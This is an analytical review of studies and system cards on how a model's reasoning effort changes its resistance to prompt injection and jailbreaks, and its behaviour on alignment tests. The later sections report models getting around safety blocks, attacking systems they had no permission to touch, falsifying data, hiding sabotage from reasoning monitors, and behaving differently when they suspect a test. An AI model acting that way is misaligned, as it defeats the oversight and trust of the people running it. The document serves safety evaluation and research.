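With a hypothetical p of 0.1% per step, the chance of exposure is about 39% over 500 steps and 86% over 2,000. The real decline was slower than a constant risk would produce. A 10% failure rate at 100 tokens implies a risk of roughly 0.1% per token, and if that risk stayed constant, almost no chain of 16,000 tokens would be clean. The reported figure of "below 20%" suggests that a fair number were. The risk is probably much higher for some prompts than for others, just as some harmful requests are much easier to jailbreak.

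How much a failure in the reasoning chain matters depends on what the attacker wants. In the injection test, a chain could fail by taking up the planted instruction even if the final answer ignored it. Wu and colleagues consider this less worrying, since the attacker usually wants to control the answer. But if a password or harmful instructions appear in a visible chain, that is a real leak.

Studies of private data have found a similar split between the answer and the reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models often became more cautious about personal information in their answers when they reasoned about it, but the reasoning itself could leak that information. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) measured both for Qwen3 8B. Turning thinking on cut the share of answers that leaked protected records from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then exposed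 a record in either the answer or the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly change the leaks that appeared only there. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found a smaller improvement in the answers of four models that use tools. Their leak rate fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some further leaks appeared only in the reasoning.

Automatic judges may exaggerate how often a model's reasoning is unsafe. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), the developer's report on a model with 7 billion parameters, used a classifier that rated 98.2% of final answers safe but only 92.6% of reasoning texts, so the share rated unsafe was about four times as high for the reasoning. But a model may have to describe a harmful request to reject it, and a classifier can mistake that description for harm.

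Most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never see the full chain of thought, so the reversal applies mainly to open models and to services that display the reasoning. But hiding the reasoning protects a model only partly. In a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal it at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

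Hiding the reasoning also doesn't protect models that call tools while they reason, since a planted instruction can trigger an action before there is any answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of them with 8,000. These models had no built-in tool use, so the experiment is only suggestive about commercial agents. Still, it is the most important of these results for people who run agents, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading the reasoning.

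### Conflicting demands

Rules can also conflict. A reader commenting on thezvi's post asked what a model trained on written rules should do when every available action might break one of them. Zaremba and colleagues' requirement that rules exist for the case covers rules for resolving conflicts as well as rules about content. If nobody has written a rule for resolving the conflict, or the model has not learned it reliably in training, the model has no firm rule to apply, however long it reasons.

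Attackers can create such conflicts on purpose. In *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered harmful requests by adding either a conflict between two of the model's own aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, or a dilemma in which refusing would supposedly hurt someone. They tested three reasoning models on more than 1,300 requests from five benchmarks, though they gave the largest model only 50 of them.

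Longer reasoning had greatly helped QwQ-32B resist prompt injection, but the model did badly here. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, direct questions succeeded 4% of the time, dilemmas 42% and conflicts between aims 49%. Removing the dilemma but keeping the same prompt format brought the rate back to about 4%, so the format did not cause the increase. Llama-Nemotron 8B was already weak, and its rate rose from 37.5% to 44% with conflicts and 50.5% with dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 12% and 18%. With 50 requests, 18% is only nine successes, so the size of the effect on this model is uncertain.

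Attacks succeeded far less often against three small models with additional safety training, averaging 3% or less under both kinds of pressure. Liu and colleagues also compared the internal activity of one of these models with that of the more vulnerable Llama-Nemotron. The added dilemmas changed Llama-Nemotron's activity much more, especially in its middle and later layers. This fits the view that safety training determines whether a model's reasoning holds up under pressure, although Liu and colleagues note that the extra training may reduce general ability somewhat.

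Liu and colleagues did not vary how long the models reasoned, so their study does not show that longer reasoning makes conflicts more dangerous. They suspect that having to weigh one principle against another makes the models unstable. If so, longer reasoning could give a model more room to justify helping, but it could also give a well-trained model more room to identify the pressure as a trick. Some of the harmful text appeared only in the reasoning, before the model refused in its final answer, so users of a service that hides the reasoning would not have seen it.

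### A more capable agent can finish the job

Extra reasoning also makes a model more competent, including at tasks it should not be doing. An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent accepts the attacker's instruction and then manages to carry it out, so

attack success rate = P(accepts) × P(completes, given that it accepts).

In an invented example, an agent at low effort accepts 10% of planted instructions and completes 40% of the tasks it accepts, so 4% of attacks succeed. At high effort, it accepts only 6% but completes 90% of those, so 5.4% succeed. Attacks succeed more often at high effort, even though the agent resists more of them, because it is better at completing the tasks it accepts.

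In Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests, attack success rose and later fell, which was a mild form of this effect on a simple task. On a long agent task, such as finding a file, reading it and sending it somewhere, the model's competence could keep improving well after its resistance to attacks has leveled off. Qwen 3.6 may have become more vulnerable in Hoang and colleagues' tests for a similar reason, since a model has to understand an elaborate prompt before it can fall for it.

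Clumsiness at low effort offers little lasting protection, because the next model may be able to complete the attacker's task at the same setting. Testers can tell clumsiness from good judgment by counting how often the agent starts the task as well as how often it finishes.

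## How much does robustness change with effort in recent models?

Extra reasoning can help a model recognize an attack but also help it carry one out, so only tests can show which effect is stronger for a given model and task. Since OpenAI's study, outside researchers have tested models released in 2025 and 2026, changing only the effort setting. In one study, high effort blocked about four fifths of the attacks that worked at minimal effort. In others, higher effort made no difference or made harmful outcomes more common.

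### Large gains that level off

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* gives the most detailed example of a large gain. It tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on 100 harmful requests, each split into pieces in three different ways and scattered through long texts, so each effort level faced 300 attacks at each text length. The table shows the share of answers that counted as safe.

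| Model and length of added text | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, none | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, average over lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

The averages in the third row are for the larger model, because 27.0% is the mean of its low-effort scores on the three kinds of split request (31%, 29% and 21%).

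With no added text, the safe rate stops rising at medium effort. The one-point difference between medium and high is well within the margin of error, which is about three points on each figure. With 64,000 tokens of added text, high effort is still 23 points safer than medium, so safety keeps improving past medium effort when the harm is harder to piece together. The researchers report that gpt-oss-120b used only about 50 reasoning tokens at low effort, 220 at medium and 599 at high. The first 170 extra tokens raised the average safe rate by 38 points, and the next 380 raised it by 16.

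The safe rate probably overstates how safe the model is at medium effort. An automatic judge scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and only a 5 counted as unsafe. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b complied fully at low effort and refused at high effort. At medium effort, its answer scored 4, meaning it contained forbidden content but did not directly fulfill the request, so it counted as safe. Results also vary between runs. In the main experiment, gpt-oss-20b was safe about 67% of the time at the same text length and its default effort, which seems to be medium, compared with 60% here. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for the safe rate's rise from 7% to 76%.

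Attack success fell even more steeply with effort when instructions were hidden in résumés. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring test built from 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. A model rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if hidden text raised the rating. Against GPT-5 mini, about 95% of attacks succeeded at minimal effort and about 20% at high effort. The larger gpt-oss model was also more robust at high effort for most of the places where the researchers hid text.

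These attacks were fixed in advance, and brief reasoning makes it easy to discount a line in a résumé that tells the reader how to grade it. An applicant who could test and reword the text would probably do better than 20%.

### Small gains and flat results

Effort made much less difference against an attacker that had learned from its failures. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra against an automated attacker on 560 prompt injection cases, with ten attempts at each.

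| Effort | Success per attempt (ASR@1) | At least one success in ten (ASR@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

The decline is steady but slight. With 560 cases, the 4.8-point gap in ASR@10 has a margin of error of about six points if the effort levels are treated as separate samples. All three levels used the same cases, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the true effect could still be close to zero. On a second set of agent tasks, the overall success rate also fell as effort rose.

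The type of task affected attack success far more than the effort level did. At low effort, 30.6% of attempts succeeded on GitHub tasks and 9.4% on shopping tasks. At high effort, the shopping rate fell to 6.7%, while the GitHub rate barely changed, at 31.4%. As with Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded repeatedly in some cases and kept failing in others, so the measured ASR@10 of 48.4% is far below the 88% expected if attempts were independent.

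The attacker had trained against a series of OpenAI models that ended with GPT-5.6 Terra at medium effort, and Yin and colleagues did not retrain it for low or high effort. An attacker trained at low effort might find weaknesses that exist only there, and one trained at high effort might find attacks that survive longer reasoning. The published attack success rates for low and high effort are therefore probably too low, and the gap between them could be larger or smaller than it looks. If training at medium effort had given the attacker a large advantage there, the medium rate should be the highest. It falls between the other two, which suggests that the advantage was small.

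Some jailbreaks seem to work equally well at any effort. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reported success rates above 85% against gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), an attack on GPT-5 mini succeeded most often at low effort (76% of 50 harmful requests) and less often at minimal and high effort. With only 50 requests, the margin of error is about 12 points, so it's uncertain which effort level is most vulnerable.

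Raising effort also made little difference on a test of restraint that involved no attacker. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of software bugs that did not exist, where the right response was to leave the code alone. The model left it alone 61.5% of the time at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt helped more than raising the effort, and the paper concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is acceptable.

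Models that screen other people's prompts for attacks may not benefit from thinking either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on this task with and without a small amount of thinking. With thinking, every model scored lower on F1, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. The test covered only low effort or a budget of 1,024 tokens, so a larger budget might have helped.

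Two findings may explain why so many of these results change little with effort. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's choice to refuse or comply is often largely settled when its reasoning begins. The effort setting may also have little effect on how much a model reasons. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models used about as many tokens on arithmetic problems at low effort as at high, so a safety test on prompts like these would compare responses with similar token use.

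A flat average can also hide changes in individual cases. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) studied ordinary problem solving, not attacks. The model Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. If safety behaves the same way, raising the effort would block some attacks and let through others that had failed before.

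### When more effort does more harm

The clearest reversal comes from *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), which connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a simulated robot arm and gave it 36 tasks. In 17 of them, an innocent request was dangerous in the particular scene, such as wiping an electronic part with a wet cloth. In eight, the user asked for something harmful, and in 11, the harmful instruction was planted in an email or other material that the model read. The paper gives percentages, which match the following counts of harmful outcomes.

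| Effort | Dangerous scene | Harmful request | Planted instruction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 26 of 36 (72.2%) |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 27 of 36 (75.0%) |
| High | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |

The 95% range is about 56% to 84% at low effort and 81% to 98% at high effort. Chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time, so the rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Low and medium effort differ by a single task. The rate for planted instructions barely changed, and the whole increase came from the other two groups. One harmful request appears to be missing from the high-effort results.

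GPT-6 Astra never refused a task or asked for confirmation at any effort level. The only safe outcomes were failed attempts: ten at low effort, nine at medium and two at high. In the earlier formula, the chance of accepting the task was 100% throughout, and higher effort raised only the chance of completing it. Higher effort therefore made harm more likely without making the model less cautious, since it already accepted every task at low effort. Sun and Zhang also ran five of the tasks once each on a real arm, and all five ended in harm.

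*RT-Safe* (2026) found a different problem with higher effort in agents that had to follow difficult routes in real time. Across 36 episodes per model and effort level, higher effort barely changed task completion (94.1% and 94.8%) but raised collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. The likely cause is delay, since the surroundings keep changing while the model reasons. The pattern did not hold for every model. OpenAI's Sol had 36.8 collisions per episode at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the higher setting. Almost no episode ended safely at any effort level, so these agents were far from ready for use.

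Other studies switch thinking on or off instead of varying its level. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), prompt injections against Qwen-Flash succeeded more often in nearly every scenario when thinking was on, and the paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at completing the injected task. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer, but made the smallest and the largest (235 billion parameters) riskier.

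A third comparison shows how much the judge can matter. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested two small models on harmful requests with no jailbreak. With thinking on, the share of responses rated safe fell from 99.0% to 97.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 99.8% to 75.0% for Pangu 7B. But Pangu with thinking on explicitly refused 86.2% of the requests, so at least 11% of its responses were refusals that the judge rated unsafe. The judge may have rated these refusals unsafe for some reason other than harmful help, perhaps because the model discussed the request.

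The opposite mistake is to treat a less capable model as a safer one. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making models cheaper to run, including storing their parameters less precisely, deleting some parameters, and compressing the memory a model keeps of earlier text. Most of these changes appeared to make two of the three models safer. On one set of 50 jailbreak prompts, compressing the memory of an 8-billion-parameter model cut its average harm score from 2.92 to about 0.7 on a six-point scale. The same change cut its score on a mathematics competition from 47% to 20%. Refusals rarely increased. Instead, the models more often tried to comply and failed. The paper did not vary reasoning effort, but low effort could make a model look safer in the same way.

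### Rules under pressure

Employers, like attackers, can put pressure on a model, for example by telling it to do something illegal. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked models to choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 are unlawful under US employment law. A random choice would be 25% unlawful on average. In a side experiment of 2,700 trials, they varied three models' thinking settings and the pressure in the prompt, with 100 trials for each combination.

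When given only a job description, all three models chose almost no unlawful questions at any setting. The table shows the average share of unlawful questions when the prompt included a company policy that required assessing candidates on forbidden subjects.

| Model | Thinking off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

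The increases from off to low are statistically clear for Gemini and Qwen, but not for Sonnet. Sonnet's thinking runs also used a different randomness setting, so thinking may not have caused its rise. For Gemini, "off" means the smallest reasoning budget the researchers could request, so it may still have done some reasoning. Qwen's results were identical at low and high, but it used only 11% more reasoning tokens at high, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning makes no difference.

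When a hiring manager's memo merely encouraged personal questions, Gemini's unlawful share fell from 51.1% with thinking off to 34.4% at high effort, although the drop was not consistent across trials. Sonnet's share fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, and Qwen's rose from 8.4% to 11.5%. These results differ from those under the formal policy, and the same model can move in opposite directions depending on how official the bad instruction sounds. Nghiem and colleagues read the formal policy results as a sign that Gemini and Qwen became more willing to do what the memo asked. A narrow definition of policy adherence would count this as following the operator's policy more closely, even though the policy was illegal.

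These studies do not track over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by effort level, so some of the gain in safe rates may come from models refusing more requests of every kind. In the long-context study, a small reasoning model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, while two versions with extra safety training refused 41.2% and 36.4%, though that comparison varied training, not effort. gpt-oss-120b was not simply refusing every fragmented request, because in a separate test it correctly pieced together 95% to 100% of harmless goals that the researchers had split up in the same way.

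### Low effort against high effort

For each study that tested several effort levels, the table gives the failure rate at the lowest setting divided by the rate at the highest, which puts the results on one scale. A ratio of 2 means a model fails twice as often at the lowest setting, and a ratio below 1 means it fails less often there. A failure is a successful attack or another unwanted outcome, such as an unlawful question or a needless edit. The ranges are rough 95% ranges, treating each level as a separate sample, and a dash marks results that are averages or approximate figures.

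| Study | Model and test | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, hidden text in résumés | about 95% | about 20% | 4.8 | – |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens of text | 93% | 24% | 3.9 | 3.2–4.8 |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | gpt-oss-120b, no added text | 28% | 8% | 3.5 | 2.3–5.3 |
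| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens of text | 88% | 37% | 2.4 | 2.0–2.8 |
| *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* | GPT-5.4 mini, needless edits | 38.5% | 34.2% | 1.1 | 0.9–1.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, injection, ASR@10 | 48.4% | 43.6% | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 |
| *Strong but Brittle* | gpt-oss, jailbreaks | over 85% | over 85% | about 1 | – |
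| Nghiem and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlawful policy | 63.4% | 71.4% | 0.9 | – |
| Sun and Zhang | GPT-6 Astra, robot arm | 72.2% | 94.3% | 0.8 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, unlawful policy | 14.5% | 22.8% | 0.6 | – |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Qwen3 235B, unlawful policy | 20.0% | 35.0% | 0.6 | – |

The ratios depend on which settings each study included. For Gemini, the ratio is 0.9 when measured from the lowest setting, thinking off, and 1.1 when measured from low effort. The studies also differ in model, task and scoring, so any explanation of the pattern is tentative.

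The benefit of more effort seems to depend more on the type of attack than on the model. The gpt-oss models appear near the top of the table for attacks that spread a harmful purpose through a text, but effort did nothing against jailbreaks designed to defeat reasoning models, where their ratio is about 1. The other large gain, in the résumé test, also came from a fixed attack that depended on the model not examining what it was reading. Effort barely helped GPT-5.6 Terra against an attacker that had already practiced against a reasoning model.

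The model was more robust at low effort than at high effort in two situations. On the robot arm, it accepted every task, and more reasoning gave it the skill it needed to finish. In the hiring test, the bad instruction was in plain view and came from an apparent authority, so there was nothing for longer reasoning to uncover.

All the large ratios also start from settings with very little reasoning, either GPT-5 mini's minimal level or the gpt-oss models' low level, where the larger model used about 50 tokens. Above medium effort, the gpt-oss models gained little robustness on short texts and much more on long ones. A low setting that still produces several hundred tokens of reasoning may therefore lose much less protection than these ratios suggest.

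## At which effort levels do developers test and report?

In the outside studies, models lost the most protection at settings that produced very little reasoning. Users therefore need to know the effort level at which a developer tested a model to tell whether the robustness score applies to them. In its system cards, OpenAI gives the level for some results but not others. The reported level is sometimes the lowest in use and sometimes the highest.

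### Lowest effort for safety, highest for capability

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to the models in ChatGPT, explicitly sets the effort level by type of evaluation. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, to capture the vast majority of usage. It ran its capability evaluations at maximum effort to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

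Both halves of the rule make sense, because a test of dangerous skills should draw out the model's full ability and a safety score should reflect the answers most people get. If low effort weakens a model, as it did gpt-oss, the rule also gives OpenAI worse safety scores than a higher setting would.

The card covers jailbreaks and prompt injections in a chapter separate from safety, and OpenAI does not repeat the rule there. The rule probably still applies, since the injection results compare the new model only with OpenAI's Instant models, the fast versions for everyday chat. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100.0% of known injections hidden in the output of connected services, while GPT-5.5 Instant resisted 99.8% after its May update. OpenAI dropped this test from its next major card because every recent model passes it, which also means it cannot show much about effort. The new models did about as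 well as their predecessors against attackers that adapted over a whole conversation, though OpenAI called those results directional rather than definitive.

Results from low-effort tests can also differ from results in the product. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages were safe, compared with 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model, a statistically significant drop. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the difference.

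The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covered two models at the time. ChatGPT's chat mode used the August version, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. The August scores therefore describe the model people chatted with, not the one that ran programs for them.

### Maximum effort for tests of restraint

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and called it its most capable broadly deployed model to date. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several alignment results "at maximum reasoning effort". Alignment tests check whether a model stays within limits while doing a task, usually without anyone attacking it.

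One test uses Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model inspects certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. The test begins just after a block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, the model runs into a barrier while working, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

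A third test used very hard hacking exercises, with a second copy of the answer planted in a system the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI ran all three tests without its system-level safeguards.

Maximum effort is probably the harsher setting for tests like these, because getting around a barrier takes skill and persistence, as finishing the harmful tasks did in the robot-arm study. Zero failures at maximum effort are therefore some reassurance about lower settings, but not proof, since a model that reasons only briefly may miss what a warning means. OpenAI cautions that zero failures in these tests do not show that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere.

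Scores can also shift when the effort level stays the same. On September 22, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, using slightly updated versions of the tests. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of trying to get around Auto-review rose from 5% to 7.3%, and its rate of attacking the planted system rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Someone comparing effort levels across test versions could mistake a change of this size for an effect of effort.

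### Jailbreak and injection scores without a level

OpenAI doesn't name an effort level in its text on jailbreaks and prompt injections. It says it tested jailbreaks on the model alone, without the classifiers that run in its products. One of the jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused to help with.

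| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The gains are very large, but the comparison is biased against the older model because the attackers aimed their prompts at earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

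OpenAI gives margins of error of between one and five points, which suggest that each category contains about 400 prompts. Those margins cover only chance in the choice of prompts, not the effect of the effort setting. Rerunning a fixed set of this size at low effort would take little compute and would be informative. If Astra's failure rate on cybersecurity prompts doubled from 8.5% to 17%, for example, the increase would be far outside the margins.

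In August, OpenAI compared its models with older Instant versions, but in September it used GPT-5.5 Thinking for the comparison. This suggests that the September tests involved at least some reasoning. Since Astra does not accept an effort of "none", the level could still be anything from low to max.

A second test used adaptive attackers over many turns. OpenAI scores it as 100% minus ASR@n, where the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that were not used in its training, which is stronger evidence of robustness than its scores on the fixed prompts.

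In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra also resisted more indirect prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol (99.79% compared with 96.23%). It resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override the developer's instructions. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker with 100 tries at indirect injection would still have about a 19% chance of at least one success against Astra, compared with 98% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both chances are probably overestimates, since real attempts are not independent.

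Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions on coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the Astra version in this test as "safeguards-enabled", so its result may not be comparable with results for the model alone.

OpenAI tested its models on office work with and without a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. It notes that users get this policy by default. The model used email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions that invited mistakes such as unauthorized purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate was 3.4% without it and 3.0% with it, although its rate of leaking data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%.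 OpenAI does not give the effort level for either run, so readers cannot judge the effect of effort as they can the effect of the policy.

Other accounts of the scores omit such details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the same day as the card, says that Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks and prompt injections but mentions no effort level. OpenAI's separate article on Astra's release repeats the cybersecurity scores of 91.5% and 59%.

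### Results that OpenAI does break down by effort

OpenAI does vary effort in other parts of its testing. In the preview card for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI said it would show a curve across effort levels instead of a single score, to give a fuller picture of what the model could do. That reason applies just as well to safety. OpenAI also reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model's gains in factual accuracy were largest at very low reasoning settings, which it could know only by testing several.

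The most detailed breakdown is for monitoring, a system-level safeguard in which a second model checks the first one's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at a range of effort levels and plotted how well a monitor could detect what each had done. Detection generally improved as the chain of thought got longer. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often wrote almost none, so a monitor that read only the reasoning missed more of what it had done. The gap in detection narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains.

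Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding sabotage from this kind of monitor when OpenAI told it to, particularly at lower effort and with step-by-step guidance. A sensitive monitor that could also see its actions caught almost all of its attempts. OpenAI's production monitor, which decides whether to alert the security team, did not always treat the sabotage as urgent. Anthropic has a related concern about Claude Mythos 5.1, which it found to be among its most capable models at controlling the contents of its own thinking.

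Low effort can therefore weaken both the model and any outside safeguard that depends on reading its reasoning. Reasoning length also affects comparisons between models. In the sabotage tests, Astra used fewer reasoning tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at every matching effort level above zero, so a difference between their scores at the same level combines the effects of training and reasoning length.

### More effort, more awareness of being tested

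High effort also creates a problem for testers, because Astra mentioned more often at max effort than at xhigh that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, spent three days with a near-final version of Astra, and its results appear in OpenAI's card. At xhigh effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At max effort, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%.

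Longer reasoning could explain the rise from 41.1% at xhigh effort to 50.6% at max, even if the model is no more suspicious, because a longer chain has more room for a remark of any kind. Suppose a remark about testing is equally likely at every point in the text, so that the chance of none appearing in a chain of length L is e^(−rL), where r is a constant rate. Then rL is −ln(1 − 0.411), or 0.53, at xhigh and −ln(1 − 0.506), or 0.71, at max. A chain about a third longer would account for the whole difference.

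Either way, the result complicates any alignment test at maximum effort. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its clean scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Apollo found very little misbehavior. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that, because of the model's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period, such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

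The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions.

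OpenAI's simulation of real use partly avoids the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model write a new ending under the system prompt used in the product. Astra seriously misbehaved in 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%). Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI's description of the method also gives no effort level.

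### Later releases

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna into ChatGPT. *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports results from their system card. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. Both did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attacker budget in the multi-turn jailbreak test.

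Bao gives an effort level only for alignment results. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Luna got around warnings in 15.9% of runs, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol did so in 28%, down from 34% for its predecessor. OpenAI said the models sometimes mistook the obstacles in its tests for prompt injections. That makes the scores harder to interpret, since a model may respond differently to a suspected attack than to an ordinary error message.

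GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol followed on November 17. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the system card. OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance during development and responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries, the point at which they decline high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting the regression plainly, but expects monitoring of reasoning to soon have little value where it matters most.

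The refusal boundary is another setting that can change a robustness score. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the boundary stricter for users it flagged as potentially high risk. A published refusal rate therefore depends on how strict the boundary was during the test as well as on how long the model reasoned.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a result can change before launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got early access to several versions of the model on October 26. One of its tests asks for help evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's biology classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards always refused,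 so testing only those would not have revealed that the underlying model refused less often than GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic and the product under test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, states which product Anthropic tested in each evaluation. Both products share the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to approved users. A reader can therefore tell whether a score includes the extra safeguards.

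Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, the company's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 also handled them better there than through the programming interface without a system prompt. Developers who build on the interface have to supply such instructions themselves, and they also choose the effort level.

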